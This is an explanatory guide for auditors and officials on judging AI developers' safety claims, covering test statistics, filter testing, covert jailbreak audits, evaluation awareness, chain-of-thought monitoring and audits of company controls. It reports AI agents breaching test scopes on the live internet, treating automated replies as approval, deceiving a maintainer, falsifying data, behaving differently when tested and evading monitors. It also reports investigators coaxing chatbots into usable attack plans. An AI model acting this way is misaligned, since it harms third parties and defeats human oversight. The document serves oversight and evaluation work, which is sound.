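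*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower limit on the worst the model could do, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that cyber tests in particular may understate the danger. Testers may fail to draw out what the model can do, or the model may get stuck at a point where a person could easily have helped it. A model may also perform below its ability if it recognises a test. The report adds that a model may score too high if its training data included the test questions.

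Failing an easy test is better evidence. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, which is probably much easier than doing the laboratory work. A model that scores below science undergraduates with no specialist training very likely lacks expert skill. If it scores above them, the testers have learned little and must use a harder test.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

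When testers run many trials without a failure, they can calculate the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with that result. Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, independently of the others. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. Unless *n* is small, this bound is very close to 3/*n*.

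| Trials without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 100 | 3 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A developer that runs 300 trials without a failure can claim a failure rate below 1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that.

To show that a model gives dangerous answers less than one time in a million, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a dangerous answer. A computer can send that many requests, but somebody has to decide whether each answer was dangerous. If a specialist took ten minutes over each, the grading would take 500,000 hours. Automatic grading is much faster, but automatic graders also make mistakes, and at this rate even very rare errors would make the result unreliable. A new version of the model may also behave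 differently, so the developer could not simply add its trials to those of the old version.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody could test safety-critical software for long enough to confirm the extremely low failure rates that people wanted from it. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), and argued that the other kinds of evidence then available could not confirm such rates either. An official who reads of a "one in a million" failure rate in an AI developer's dossier should therefore ask what supports it besides testing.

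### Model A's filter

Claim 2 in the invented dossier is that Model A's filter blocks at least 99 per cent of prohibited requests. Suppose an outside tester sends the filter 1,000 prohibited requests it has not seen before, at the settings users will have, and six get through. The filter has blocked 99.4 per cent, and the developer's slide lists claim 2 as confirmed.

Six failures in 1,000 requests are too many to establish the blocking rate that the developer claims for its filter. The 95 per cent interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 per cent, so the filter may block as few as 98.7 per cent of such requests. An auditor who cares only about the upper limit can use a slightly more lenient calculation, but that still gives about 1.2 per cent.

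The result doesn't refute the claim either. By the 95 per cent interval, a test of 1,000 requests would confirm claim 2 only if three or fewer got through, and refute it only if 18 or more did. Anything in between leaves the question open, and the tester would need to send more requests. If 18 of 3,000 got through, the same 0.6 per cent, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.95 per cent, which would confirm the claim.

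These conclusions hold only for requests like those in the test. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 requests were crude and 200 were disguised, and that all six failures were among the disguised ones. The failure rate for disguised requests would then be 3 per cent, with an interval from about 1.1 to 6.4 per cent. That would refute the claim for disguised requests, which a determined attacker is most likely to send, even though the overall result left the claim open. The developer should therefore report each group separately.

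The tester also needs 1,000 requests that differ in substance. If the tester wrote 50 and had a computer reword each one 20 times, the filter might treat all 20 versions of a request alike, and the test could provide little more evidence than 50 trials. Even with no failures, 50 independent trials would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent.

#### What 99 per cent means against a persistent attacker

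If the filter blocks exactly 99 per cent of attempts and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the probability that it blocks them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one request through. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95 per cent.

Real attempts are seldom independent, which can help either the attacker or the developer. An attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Once a disguised request works, the same disguise may work nearly every time, and the attacker can pass it on to others. But an attacker who repeats one request 100 times against a filter that always gives the same answer has in effect tried only once. The developer may also suspend the account after, say, five suspicious requests, so that the attacker must start again with a new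 account.

The 63 per cent figure therefore illustrates how quickly small chances add up, but it is not a forecast. To judge the real risk, officials would need to know how many attempts a user gets before the developer reacts, how quickly the developer can close a gap once someone finds it, and whether the testers could adapt their requests as an attacker would. They would also need to know how useful a single prohibited answer is, since one may be of little help to someone who needs dozens of correct answers in a row.

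### Model A and biological weapons

Claim 1 is that Model A stays below the developer's threshold for help with biological weapons. Test questions alone can't settle this, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping a beginner do it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the difference directly. In summer 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

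Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) finished the core tasks. The group with AI was 0.79 times as likely to finish, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it, so "no significant difference" in this trial does not mean that the models gave no help. By the usual statistical conventions, researchers would need more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

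The participants with AI did get further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had registered in advance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

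The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology tests can exaggerate how much a model helps beginners. But the models it tested were more than a year old by the end of 2026, so the trial is poor evidence for claim 1 when a developer makes that claim about a model released then.

For claim 1 an official should look for a mix of evidence on Model A itself:

- Knowledge tests on the version due for release, with the safeguards off, a human baseline, and a passing score that the developer fixed beforehand.
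- A record of the elicitation, including the hours spent, the tools that the model could use, and whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped.
- Longer planning and troubleshooting tasks that specialists grade without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the answer. The report should give the best answers as well as the average, since one dangerous answer may be enough.
- A controlled trial in which beginners work with Model A or with the internet alone, in groups large enough to detect a worrying difference.
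- Tests by outside specialists, including government ones, who choose their own questions. SecureBio has assessed several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

The developer does not always need to do everything on the list. If Model A did badly on an easy test after a serious effort at elicitation, a large laboratory trial would waste money. Suppose instead that the developer had set 60 per cent as the score that would cause concern, and Model A answered 104 of 200 questions correctly. Its score of 52 per cent, with an interval from about 45 to 59 per cent, would narrowly support claim 1, but only for the elicitation the testers had tried. If an outside specialist later gave Model A better tools and it scored 61 per cent in a valid test, claim 1 would be false by the developer's own criterion.

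Officials should also compare the claim with what other developers report. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 has the capabilities the company associates with making known chemical or biological weapons. If Model A is about as capable as Opus 5.5 in other sciences but seems much weaker in biology, the developer may have removed the relevant knowledge, or its testers may not have tried very hard. The developer should be able to say which explanation is correct.

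When the evidence is mixed, a cautious developer can say that it cannot rule the capability out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers that have given such warnings about biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. If the developer of Model A could not rule the capability out, it would have to withdraw claim 1 and rely on its safeguards, and the doubts about its filter would matter much more.

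### Tests that the developer does not choose

A developer that picks the requests for a filter test can, even unintentionally, pick those that its filter handles well. GAO, the congressional watchdog, avoided this problem in its covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, whose results it published on 18 November 2026. The developers did not know about the tests in advance, so they could not prepare a special version or watch the test accounts more closely than others.

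GAO chose the four products from survey and web-traffic data, MeriTalk reports. It randomly assigned two to a scenario involving mass casualties and two to one involving economic harm. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) says the investigators posed as ordinary subscribers with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prepared requests, which failed on all four products, and then adapted to the answers they got.

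They had also decided in advance to stop as soon as a product gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. This rule made it possible for a product to pass, but it also limits what the results can show. Investigators who stop at their first success learn that a safeguard can fail and roughly how soon, but not how often it fails.

All four products refused some requests but gave usable information well before the time limit. GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable", meaning that a person could probably carry them out, but did not predict that an attack would succeed. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions errors in the products' answers, such as inaccurate maps and a proposed date on which no event was scheduled.

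OpenAI's response to GAO illustrates the difficulty with claim 2. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers to the investigators and found that three fell short of its current policy. About 99.1 per cent of the answers were therefore acceptable to OpenAI, yet GAO still obtained information that it considered usable in an attack. The 99.1 per cent isn't a block rate, because some of the requests may have been permitted. But it shows how a product can do well when a developer grades each answer separately and still fail over a whole conversation. Officials should ask whether a developer has graded separate answers or whole conversations.

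The companies made some fair objections. OpenAI argued that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators found elsewhere or worked out themselves. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Without a comparison group like the one in the biology trial, GAO cannot say how much more dangerous the chatbots made its investigators.

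GAO did not disclose its methods or say which product gave which result, and that is a problem for the companies too. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO could share such details with the companies in confidence, as AISI does with the developers whose models it tests.

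Covert tests also go out of date. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), and the companies had changed their products by the time GAO published its report. OpenAI says that it sent the requests that had produced the 325 answers to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and that the model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. IBTimes UK notes that nobody outside the company had verified this. Even a verified comparison would be weak, because GAO's investigators changed their requests in response to each refusal, and replaying old requests leaves out that adaptation. To find out whether the new safeguards are better, GAO would have to send its investigators back with the same time limit and let them adapt again.

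## Judging evidence about how the model behaves outside tests

Tests of biology or hacking skill measure a model's *ability*, or what it can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. Claim 3 in the invented dossier, that Model A stays within its authorised scope when working as an agent, is about its *tendency*, or what it does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. A model may be able to break into other people's systems but never try, or may try often and usually fail.

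Auditors find it much harder to establish what a model tends to do than what it can do. A model that completes an attack in a laboratory can do so elsewhere, but whether it attacks something unprompted may depend on how hard its task is, which tools it has, and how clear its instructions are about what is off limits. A test in which the model does not misbehave therefore supports a conclusion about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Before release, auditors have little real use to compare with the test.

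### Two tests that ranked the same models in opposite order

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test to see whether its models would do something similar again. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company took some of the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and added a second target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the second target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

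Britain's AISI got the opposite ranking. It tested the models in a simulation, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, though Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* notes that AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests.

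An official who saw only one of these results would have reached the wrong conclusion about which model to worry about. OpenAI cautioned that a rate of zero in its test, which had only two planted targets, did not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

The instructions also made a large difference to how often Astra attacked outside targets. In early results that AISI supplied for the system card, it did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The first rate, about 12 per cent, is well below the 29.2 per cent that AISI published later in the month. Comparing the two figures requires knowing which runs each one covers.

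Astra often asked for permission before it acted. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Claim 3 needs a rule for these cases, or the developer and the auditor could count the same run differently.

### The July runs on the open internet

AISI based the simulation on real events, including some in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026 that tested seven models on simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence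 of real harm.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. The instructions named several systems as out of bounds but, as OpenAI points out, did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. However, these faults don't explain all the misbehaviour, because some of it occurred even when the agents had what they needed to solve the task properly.

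Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action, but this share cannot be taken as the rate at which the model would misbehave in such tasks, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that it had left behind. The runs do show that the behaviour can happen outside a simulation, which simulated runs could not have proved.

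AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and called its evidence so far mixed. It had a related problem with Astra, whose reasoning often raised the possibility that its surroundings were simulated. If Astra attacked only targets that it correctly took to be fake, the 29.2 per cent would be much weaker evidence about real systems. OpenAI adds that, in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before going out of scope. A model that makes that mistake could do real damage while treating the work as an exercise.

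### Evaluation awareness and the Volkswagen precedent

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting them with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their pollution controls in full only during a test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving cars with measuring equipment on board.

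Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, creates the same kind of gap between behavior in tests and in ordinary use as Volkswagen's software did. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas an AI model can learn in training to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it. Investigators could look for the rule in Volkswagen's code, but an AI model has no such line of code to find. The cars also always looked cleaner under test, while an AI model may look better because it is being careful or, as with Astra, worse because it does not take the simulation seriously.

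Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting the runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test. In joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in 2025, that share rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one training run. The two organisations also trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information), and the rate of such actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that a growing ability to recognise tests may have skewed the results.

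The 2026 figures in the table, which come from the Astra system card, depend heavily on the kind of test. Only Apollo's are above 20.6 per cent. Apollo tested for deception and sabotage in invented situations, while OpenAI replayed coding work that its own staff had given to models.

| Model | Situation | Runs in which the reasoning mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| Several models | The original work by OpenAI staff | 0.76 per cent |
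| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replay of that work | 2.8 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replay of that work | 9.6 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high effort | 27.7 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high effort | 41.1 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6 per cent |

The first row shows that models occasionally mistake real work for a test. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of awareness, according to passages from its system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

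Other methods do not rely on what the model writes. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of real use and of tests from recent system cards, and measured how reliably models can recognise the tests. Their software also rates how easy each test is to spot, so an auditor could run it on a developer's tests and give less weight to the obvious ones. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied did so at some stage of their processing, so a model may register a test without mentioning it.

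#### What awareness does to a test result

Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of its test runs. If it breaks the rules at rate *b*₁ in those runs and *b*₀ in the rest, the tester observes

observed rate = *a* × *b*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *b*₀.

If the runs that the model doesn't recognise as tests resemble real use, officials care mainly about *b*₀, the rate of misbehaviour in those runs. If a model recognises half its tests and behaves perfectly in those, an observed rate of 1 per cent means that *b*₀ is 2 per cent. If it recognises nearly all of them, the results contain almost no information about *b*₀. Counting how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested doesn't establish *a*, the share of runs it recognises as tests, because it may recognise some without saying so.

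Apollo faced this problem with Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra's reasoning often mentioned being tested, so Apollo concluded that low rates like this were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions another case in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for much the same reason.

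### What auditors can do about it

Auditors can make tests harder for a model to recognise by drawing them from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding agent, and kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each generated a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor checked for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

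To check the realism, OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of runs, one original and one replayed by Astra. The judge mistook the replay for the original 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. The replays imitate real work much better than an invented scenario does, and Astra mentioned being tested far less often than in Apollo's tests. But the method covers only one turn of each conversation, and OpenAI's engineers do not use the model as its customers do. OpenAI regards the results as a guide to internal deployment more than to public release.

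An auditor can also exclude runs in which the model mentioned a test. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned one, Astra had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer across all tasks. The excluded tasks therefore do not explain Astra's better record in this test, though Astra could still have done better because it recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

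Researchers have not settled how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did when they didn't say so. In another, recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. A high rate of test awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't prove that the result is wrong.

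The most direct approach is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and run the test again. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had pointed out that it was being tested or refused to answer in about 13 per cent of runs of one test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic found internal signals for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" and weakened them. The model then mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It still did at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

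Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminded the model of its ethical principles, and did not think the model was trying to fool anyone. The motive makes little difference to an auditor, because the model will not get that reminder when customers use it.

An auditor can learn more from this experiment than from a count of mentions, because the experiment changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. However, a signal for suspicious content may also serve other purposes, and turning it down could make a model less wary of real tricks. The method also requires white-box access.

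### Written reasoning as evidence

Many of these methods depend on the model's chain of thought, which can show whether a harmful action was a mistake or part of a plan. The action alone may not show this. METR and others who investigated the Hugging Face break-in relied heavily on the chain of thought. According to one commentator cited in Fortune (2026), reading it was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

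On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* that this evidence had become less reliable. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. Much of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which often left out what a monitor would need. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty reasoning more often.

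OpenAI measured how well its models can control their written reasoning by giving them tasks that combined an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as writing it entirely in lower-case letters. When the reasoning ran to roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. A model that can follow such an instruction might also be able to keep a plan out of its reasoning, though the test does not show that it would tend to do so.

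When OpenAI told Astra to hide misbehaviour, the model could deliberately do badly in a test without alerting a monitor designed to catch this, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without triggering the most urgent alarm in OpenAI's monitoring system. A more sensitive monitor that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal one line of reasoning inside another. For now, the risk therefore lies mainly in tasks that the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and Astra can do many more of those than earlier models could.

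These findings also affect OpenAI's comparison of the two models, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks by reading the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may have missed some misbehaviour, which would explain part of the fall from 73 flags to 34. Test awareness may also be undercounted, because a model that writes less has fewer chances to mention a test.

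An auditor can still learn a lot from a chain of thought that describes a breach, especially if the logs confirm it. A chain of thought that mentions no breach is much weaker evidence that none occurred. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. The problem has grown since then, as GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to Mowshowitz's account of its system card.

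### Model A's third claim

The hypothetical developer supports claim 3 with 400 test runs in which Model A took no action outside its written permissions. The rule of three, which divides three by the number of runs without a breach, gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the breach rate of about 0.75 per cent. If customers start 100,000 runs a day, there could be up to 750 breaches a day at that bound. The developer would need 300,000 runs without a breach to lower the bound to one breach a day.

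Even the figure of 750 breaches a day assumes that Model A behaves in the tests as it will with customers. Suppose that in 160 of the 400 runs its reasoning mentioned a test. If the auditor sets those aside, 240 runs remain, and the bound rises to 1.25 per cent, or 1,250 breaches a day. If Model A also recognised the other 240 as tests without mentioning it, the tests would set no bound on its behaviour with customers.

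The mix of tasks matters just as much. AISI's agents misbehaved on problems that were very hard or seemed impossible, so 400 easy tasks would leave out the situations where a breach is most likely. The auditor should ask for runs in which the permitted method fails, and others with the vague instructions that customers write.

The developer may have better evidence in its own records, because its staff have used Model A for several months. If the logs showed no breaches in 20,000 agent runs, the bound would be 0.015 per cent, or 15 breaches in 100,000 daily runs. Like the researchers' drive in the Volkswagens, this would measure the product in real use. But it would cover only the kind of work that the staff do, and someone would have to search the logs properly. If the search could detect only half of all breaches, the bound would double to 30 a day.

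Breaches can go unnoticed in practice. The behaviour in AISI's July runs began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a system. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and began to search its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Until somebody does the same for Model A, "no breaches" may mean only that nobody has found one.

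### What an auditor can say about alignment

No test available in December 2026 would justify an auditor in saying that a frontier model is aligned. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned at the launch of the company's Astra model that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. An auditor can responsibly report what a named version of a model did on described tasks, whether it did better than an earlier version on the same tasks, and how often it appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

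For Model A, the auditor might write: "In 400 runs of version 1.0, we found no action outside the written permissions. In 160 of those runs, the model's reasoning mentioned a test. We did not examine the model's internals, and we cannot estimate how often it would exceed its permissions when customers use it." Even with no violations found in 400 runs, the evidence would not support a much stronger conclusion.

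## Checking the company's security, decisions and incident records

An auditor has to examine the company to learn whether Model A's developer reviewed each internal deployment, who can copy the weights, and what managers do when a safety researcher objects to a release. Testers cannot learn these things from the model, however well they examine it. At the end of 2025, few outside assessors examined companies. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors concentrated on models and paid little attention to how developers make decisions about risk.

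Good results on the model do not make up for weak security. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen. They also argue that auditors can spot errors in a document more easily if they know who wrote it and what the writer stood to gain. If staff admit in interviews that they rush reviews, the auditor should also examine the test scores more closely.

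### How an auditor tests a control

A *control* is a rule or mechanism that should prevent or catch a failure, such as the rule that someone must review Model A before staff use it internally for a new purpose. The auditor starts by reading the written policy to learn who must do what, by when, and what record this should leave. If the policy requires reviews only "as appropriate", no record could show a breach, and the auditor should report that first.

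The auditor then traces one case from start to finish. At the invented developer, this might be the deployment in which Model A checks the company's own code. The auditor would ask for the original request, the test results that the reviewer saw, the reviewer's comments, the approval, and the system log of when engineers got access. If they got access on Monday and the approval is dated Wednesday, the review was late. The auditor can't tell from one case how often this happens, but does learn where the records are and which ones staff can edit afterwards.

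To learn how often it happens, the auditor should draw a sample of reviews rather than let the developer choose them, because a developer asked for "some typical reviews" will tend to pick tidy ones.

Auditors can use interviews to learn what people never wrote down. For example, an auditor might ask when a reviewer last refused a request, and put the question to both the engineer who wanted the deployment and the colleague who reviewed it. The auditor should interview them separately, because a junior employee is likely to agree with a manager's account. If the reviewer remembers two refusals and the engineer has never heard of any, the refusals may have had no effect.

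Finally, the auditor compares the interviews and internal records with the company's public statements. The developer should be able to explain any discrepancy, though a discrepancy doesn't prove dishonesty, because people forget things and records contain mistakes.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

A control can be well designed and still fail in daily use. Accountants make this distinction in *SOC 2* reports, which technology companies commonly show to business customers. For each report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, matters such as confidentiality and privacy.

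In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests their *operating effectiveness*, meaning whether they worked throughout a period, often three to twelve months. The Type II report lists the tests and any failures found.

Suppose Model A's developer requires two people to approve any copying of the weights. For a Type I report, the accountant might confirm that the system was set to require both approvals on 1 March. For a Type II report covering March to August, the accountant would select copies made in those months and check whether two people had approved each one. This might show that an engineer had twice copied the weights using an emergency account that required no approval.

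An official who receives a SOC 2 report should check its type, the period it covers, the failures it lists and its description of the systems covered. A report on the chatbot service may leave out the computers on which the company trains its models and the controls that contractors operate. Even a Type II report that lists no failures provides no evidence about whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

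*ISO/IEC 42001*, an international standard published in December 2023, deals specifically with AI. To be certified, a company must have an AI management system that includes a policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risk and of effects on people, internal audits, and a procedure for correcting faults. An outside certification body checks that the company has this system and uses it. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check each year.

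The standard does not limit dangerous capabilities, and the certification body doesn't test what a model can do. The company sets its own objectives, chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and decides which of the standard's suggested controls apply to it, though it must justify leaving any out. For a frontier developer, the certificate is fair evidence that somebody is responsible for AI risk and that the company has a routine for managing it, but very weak evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic announced that it had been certified in January 2025, and in the following year its cyber tests ran for months with an internet connection that nobody at the company had noticed.

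### Model A's fourth claim

The invented developer claims that every internal deployment of Model A received the review its safety framework requires. Suppose it gives the auditor a list of 500 deployments. The auditor picks 59 at random and finds that each received a proper review on time.

If 5 per cent of the deployments had a late or missing review, the probability of drawing 59 records without finding one would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8 per cent. With 58 records it would be 5.1 per cent, so 59 is the smallest sample that brings the probability below 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the listed deployments break the rule.

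That is much less than the developer claimed, since up to 24 of the 500 deployments could have gone unreviewed. To support the word "every", the auditor would have to check all 500. This may be feasible, because a computer can match the dates and a person needs to read only a sample of the reviews to see whether they had any substance.

One late review among the 59 would refute the claim and raise the upper bound on the share of deviations to about 7.8 per cent. An auditor who expects one deviation and still wants to support "fewer than 5 per cent" needs a sample of 93. The auditor should choose the sample size beforehand, because drawing records until the result looks acceptable can produce an acceptable result by luck.

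A random sample also gives every deployment the same weight, whatever its risk. If three of the 500 allow Model A to change the company's training code, a sample of 59 has about a 69 per cent chance of missing all three. The auditor should check every such deployment and sample the rest.

#### Is the list complete?

These figures apply only to deployments on the list. Suppose the company's computing records show 550 internal deployments of Model A, 50 of which the list leaves out. A sample drawn from the list could not include any of those 50, however large it was. If nobody reviewed them, at least 9 per cent of all deployments lacked a review, even though every deployment in the sample had been reviewed.

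To test whether the list is complete, the auditor has to start from a source that the list's author did not compile. Every running copy of a model uses chips, and the software that allocates them usually records which job ran where and for whom. The auditor can sample jobs that ran Model A from these records and check whether each is on the list. Login records, internal budgets and bills from cloud providers may reveal other uses, especially where a team rented computers elsewhere. The incident log may also mention uses of Model A that are missing from the list.

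The auditor also needs to know what the developer counts as one deployment. If 12 teams use the same internal tool with different permissions and the developer lists it only once, 11 of those uses may not have been assessed. A developer might also leave out systems that it calls experiments but has been running for months.

The developer also supplies the computing records, so a determined company could falsify them along with the list. Brundage and colleagues consider it technically difficult to account for all computing power, and they expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take much of the accounting on trust. Unexplained use is still worth investigating, because the company may be concealing something or may not know what its staff are running.

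### The records worth asking for

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to design their own safety practices while letting government bodies verify their claims. A published framework contains only the company's intentions, so it is not enough to verify those claims. The following records are better evidence of what the company's staff did.

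| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Deployment approvals and overruled objections | Approvals dated after use began; who overruled an objection, and the reason they gave at the time |
| Access to model weights | How many people can copy them; copies without approval; accounts still open after their owners left |
| Incident log | When each incident happened, when staff found it, and when they told those affected; whether the log includes failed attempts |
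| Whistleblower reports | How many there were, who investigated, what changed, and what happened to the person who reported |
| Changes to the safety framework | The date of each change, who approved it, and any test result that would have failed under the old wording |
| Contractor arrangements | Who must check that a test is sealed off from the internet, and how quickly each side must report a fault |

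A record with no overruled objections needs as much attention as one with many. If a large developer has none in a year, its managers may always listen to their safety staff, or the staff may have given up objecting. Separate interviews are the best way to find out which.

The auditor can protect employees by reading whistleblower reports with the names removed, and can read security files on the company's premises. If the developer still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. The audit report should at least name the missing record, so that readers don't assume the model weights are secure just because the report doesn't mention them.

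### The misconfigured cyber tests

In spring and summer 2026, models from several developers got into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to involve only invented companies. Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran the test environments.

Anthropic published the fullest account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, the earliest in April. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

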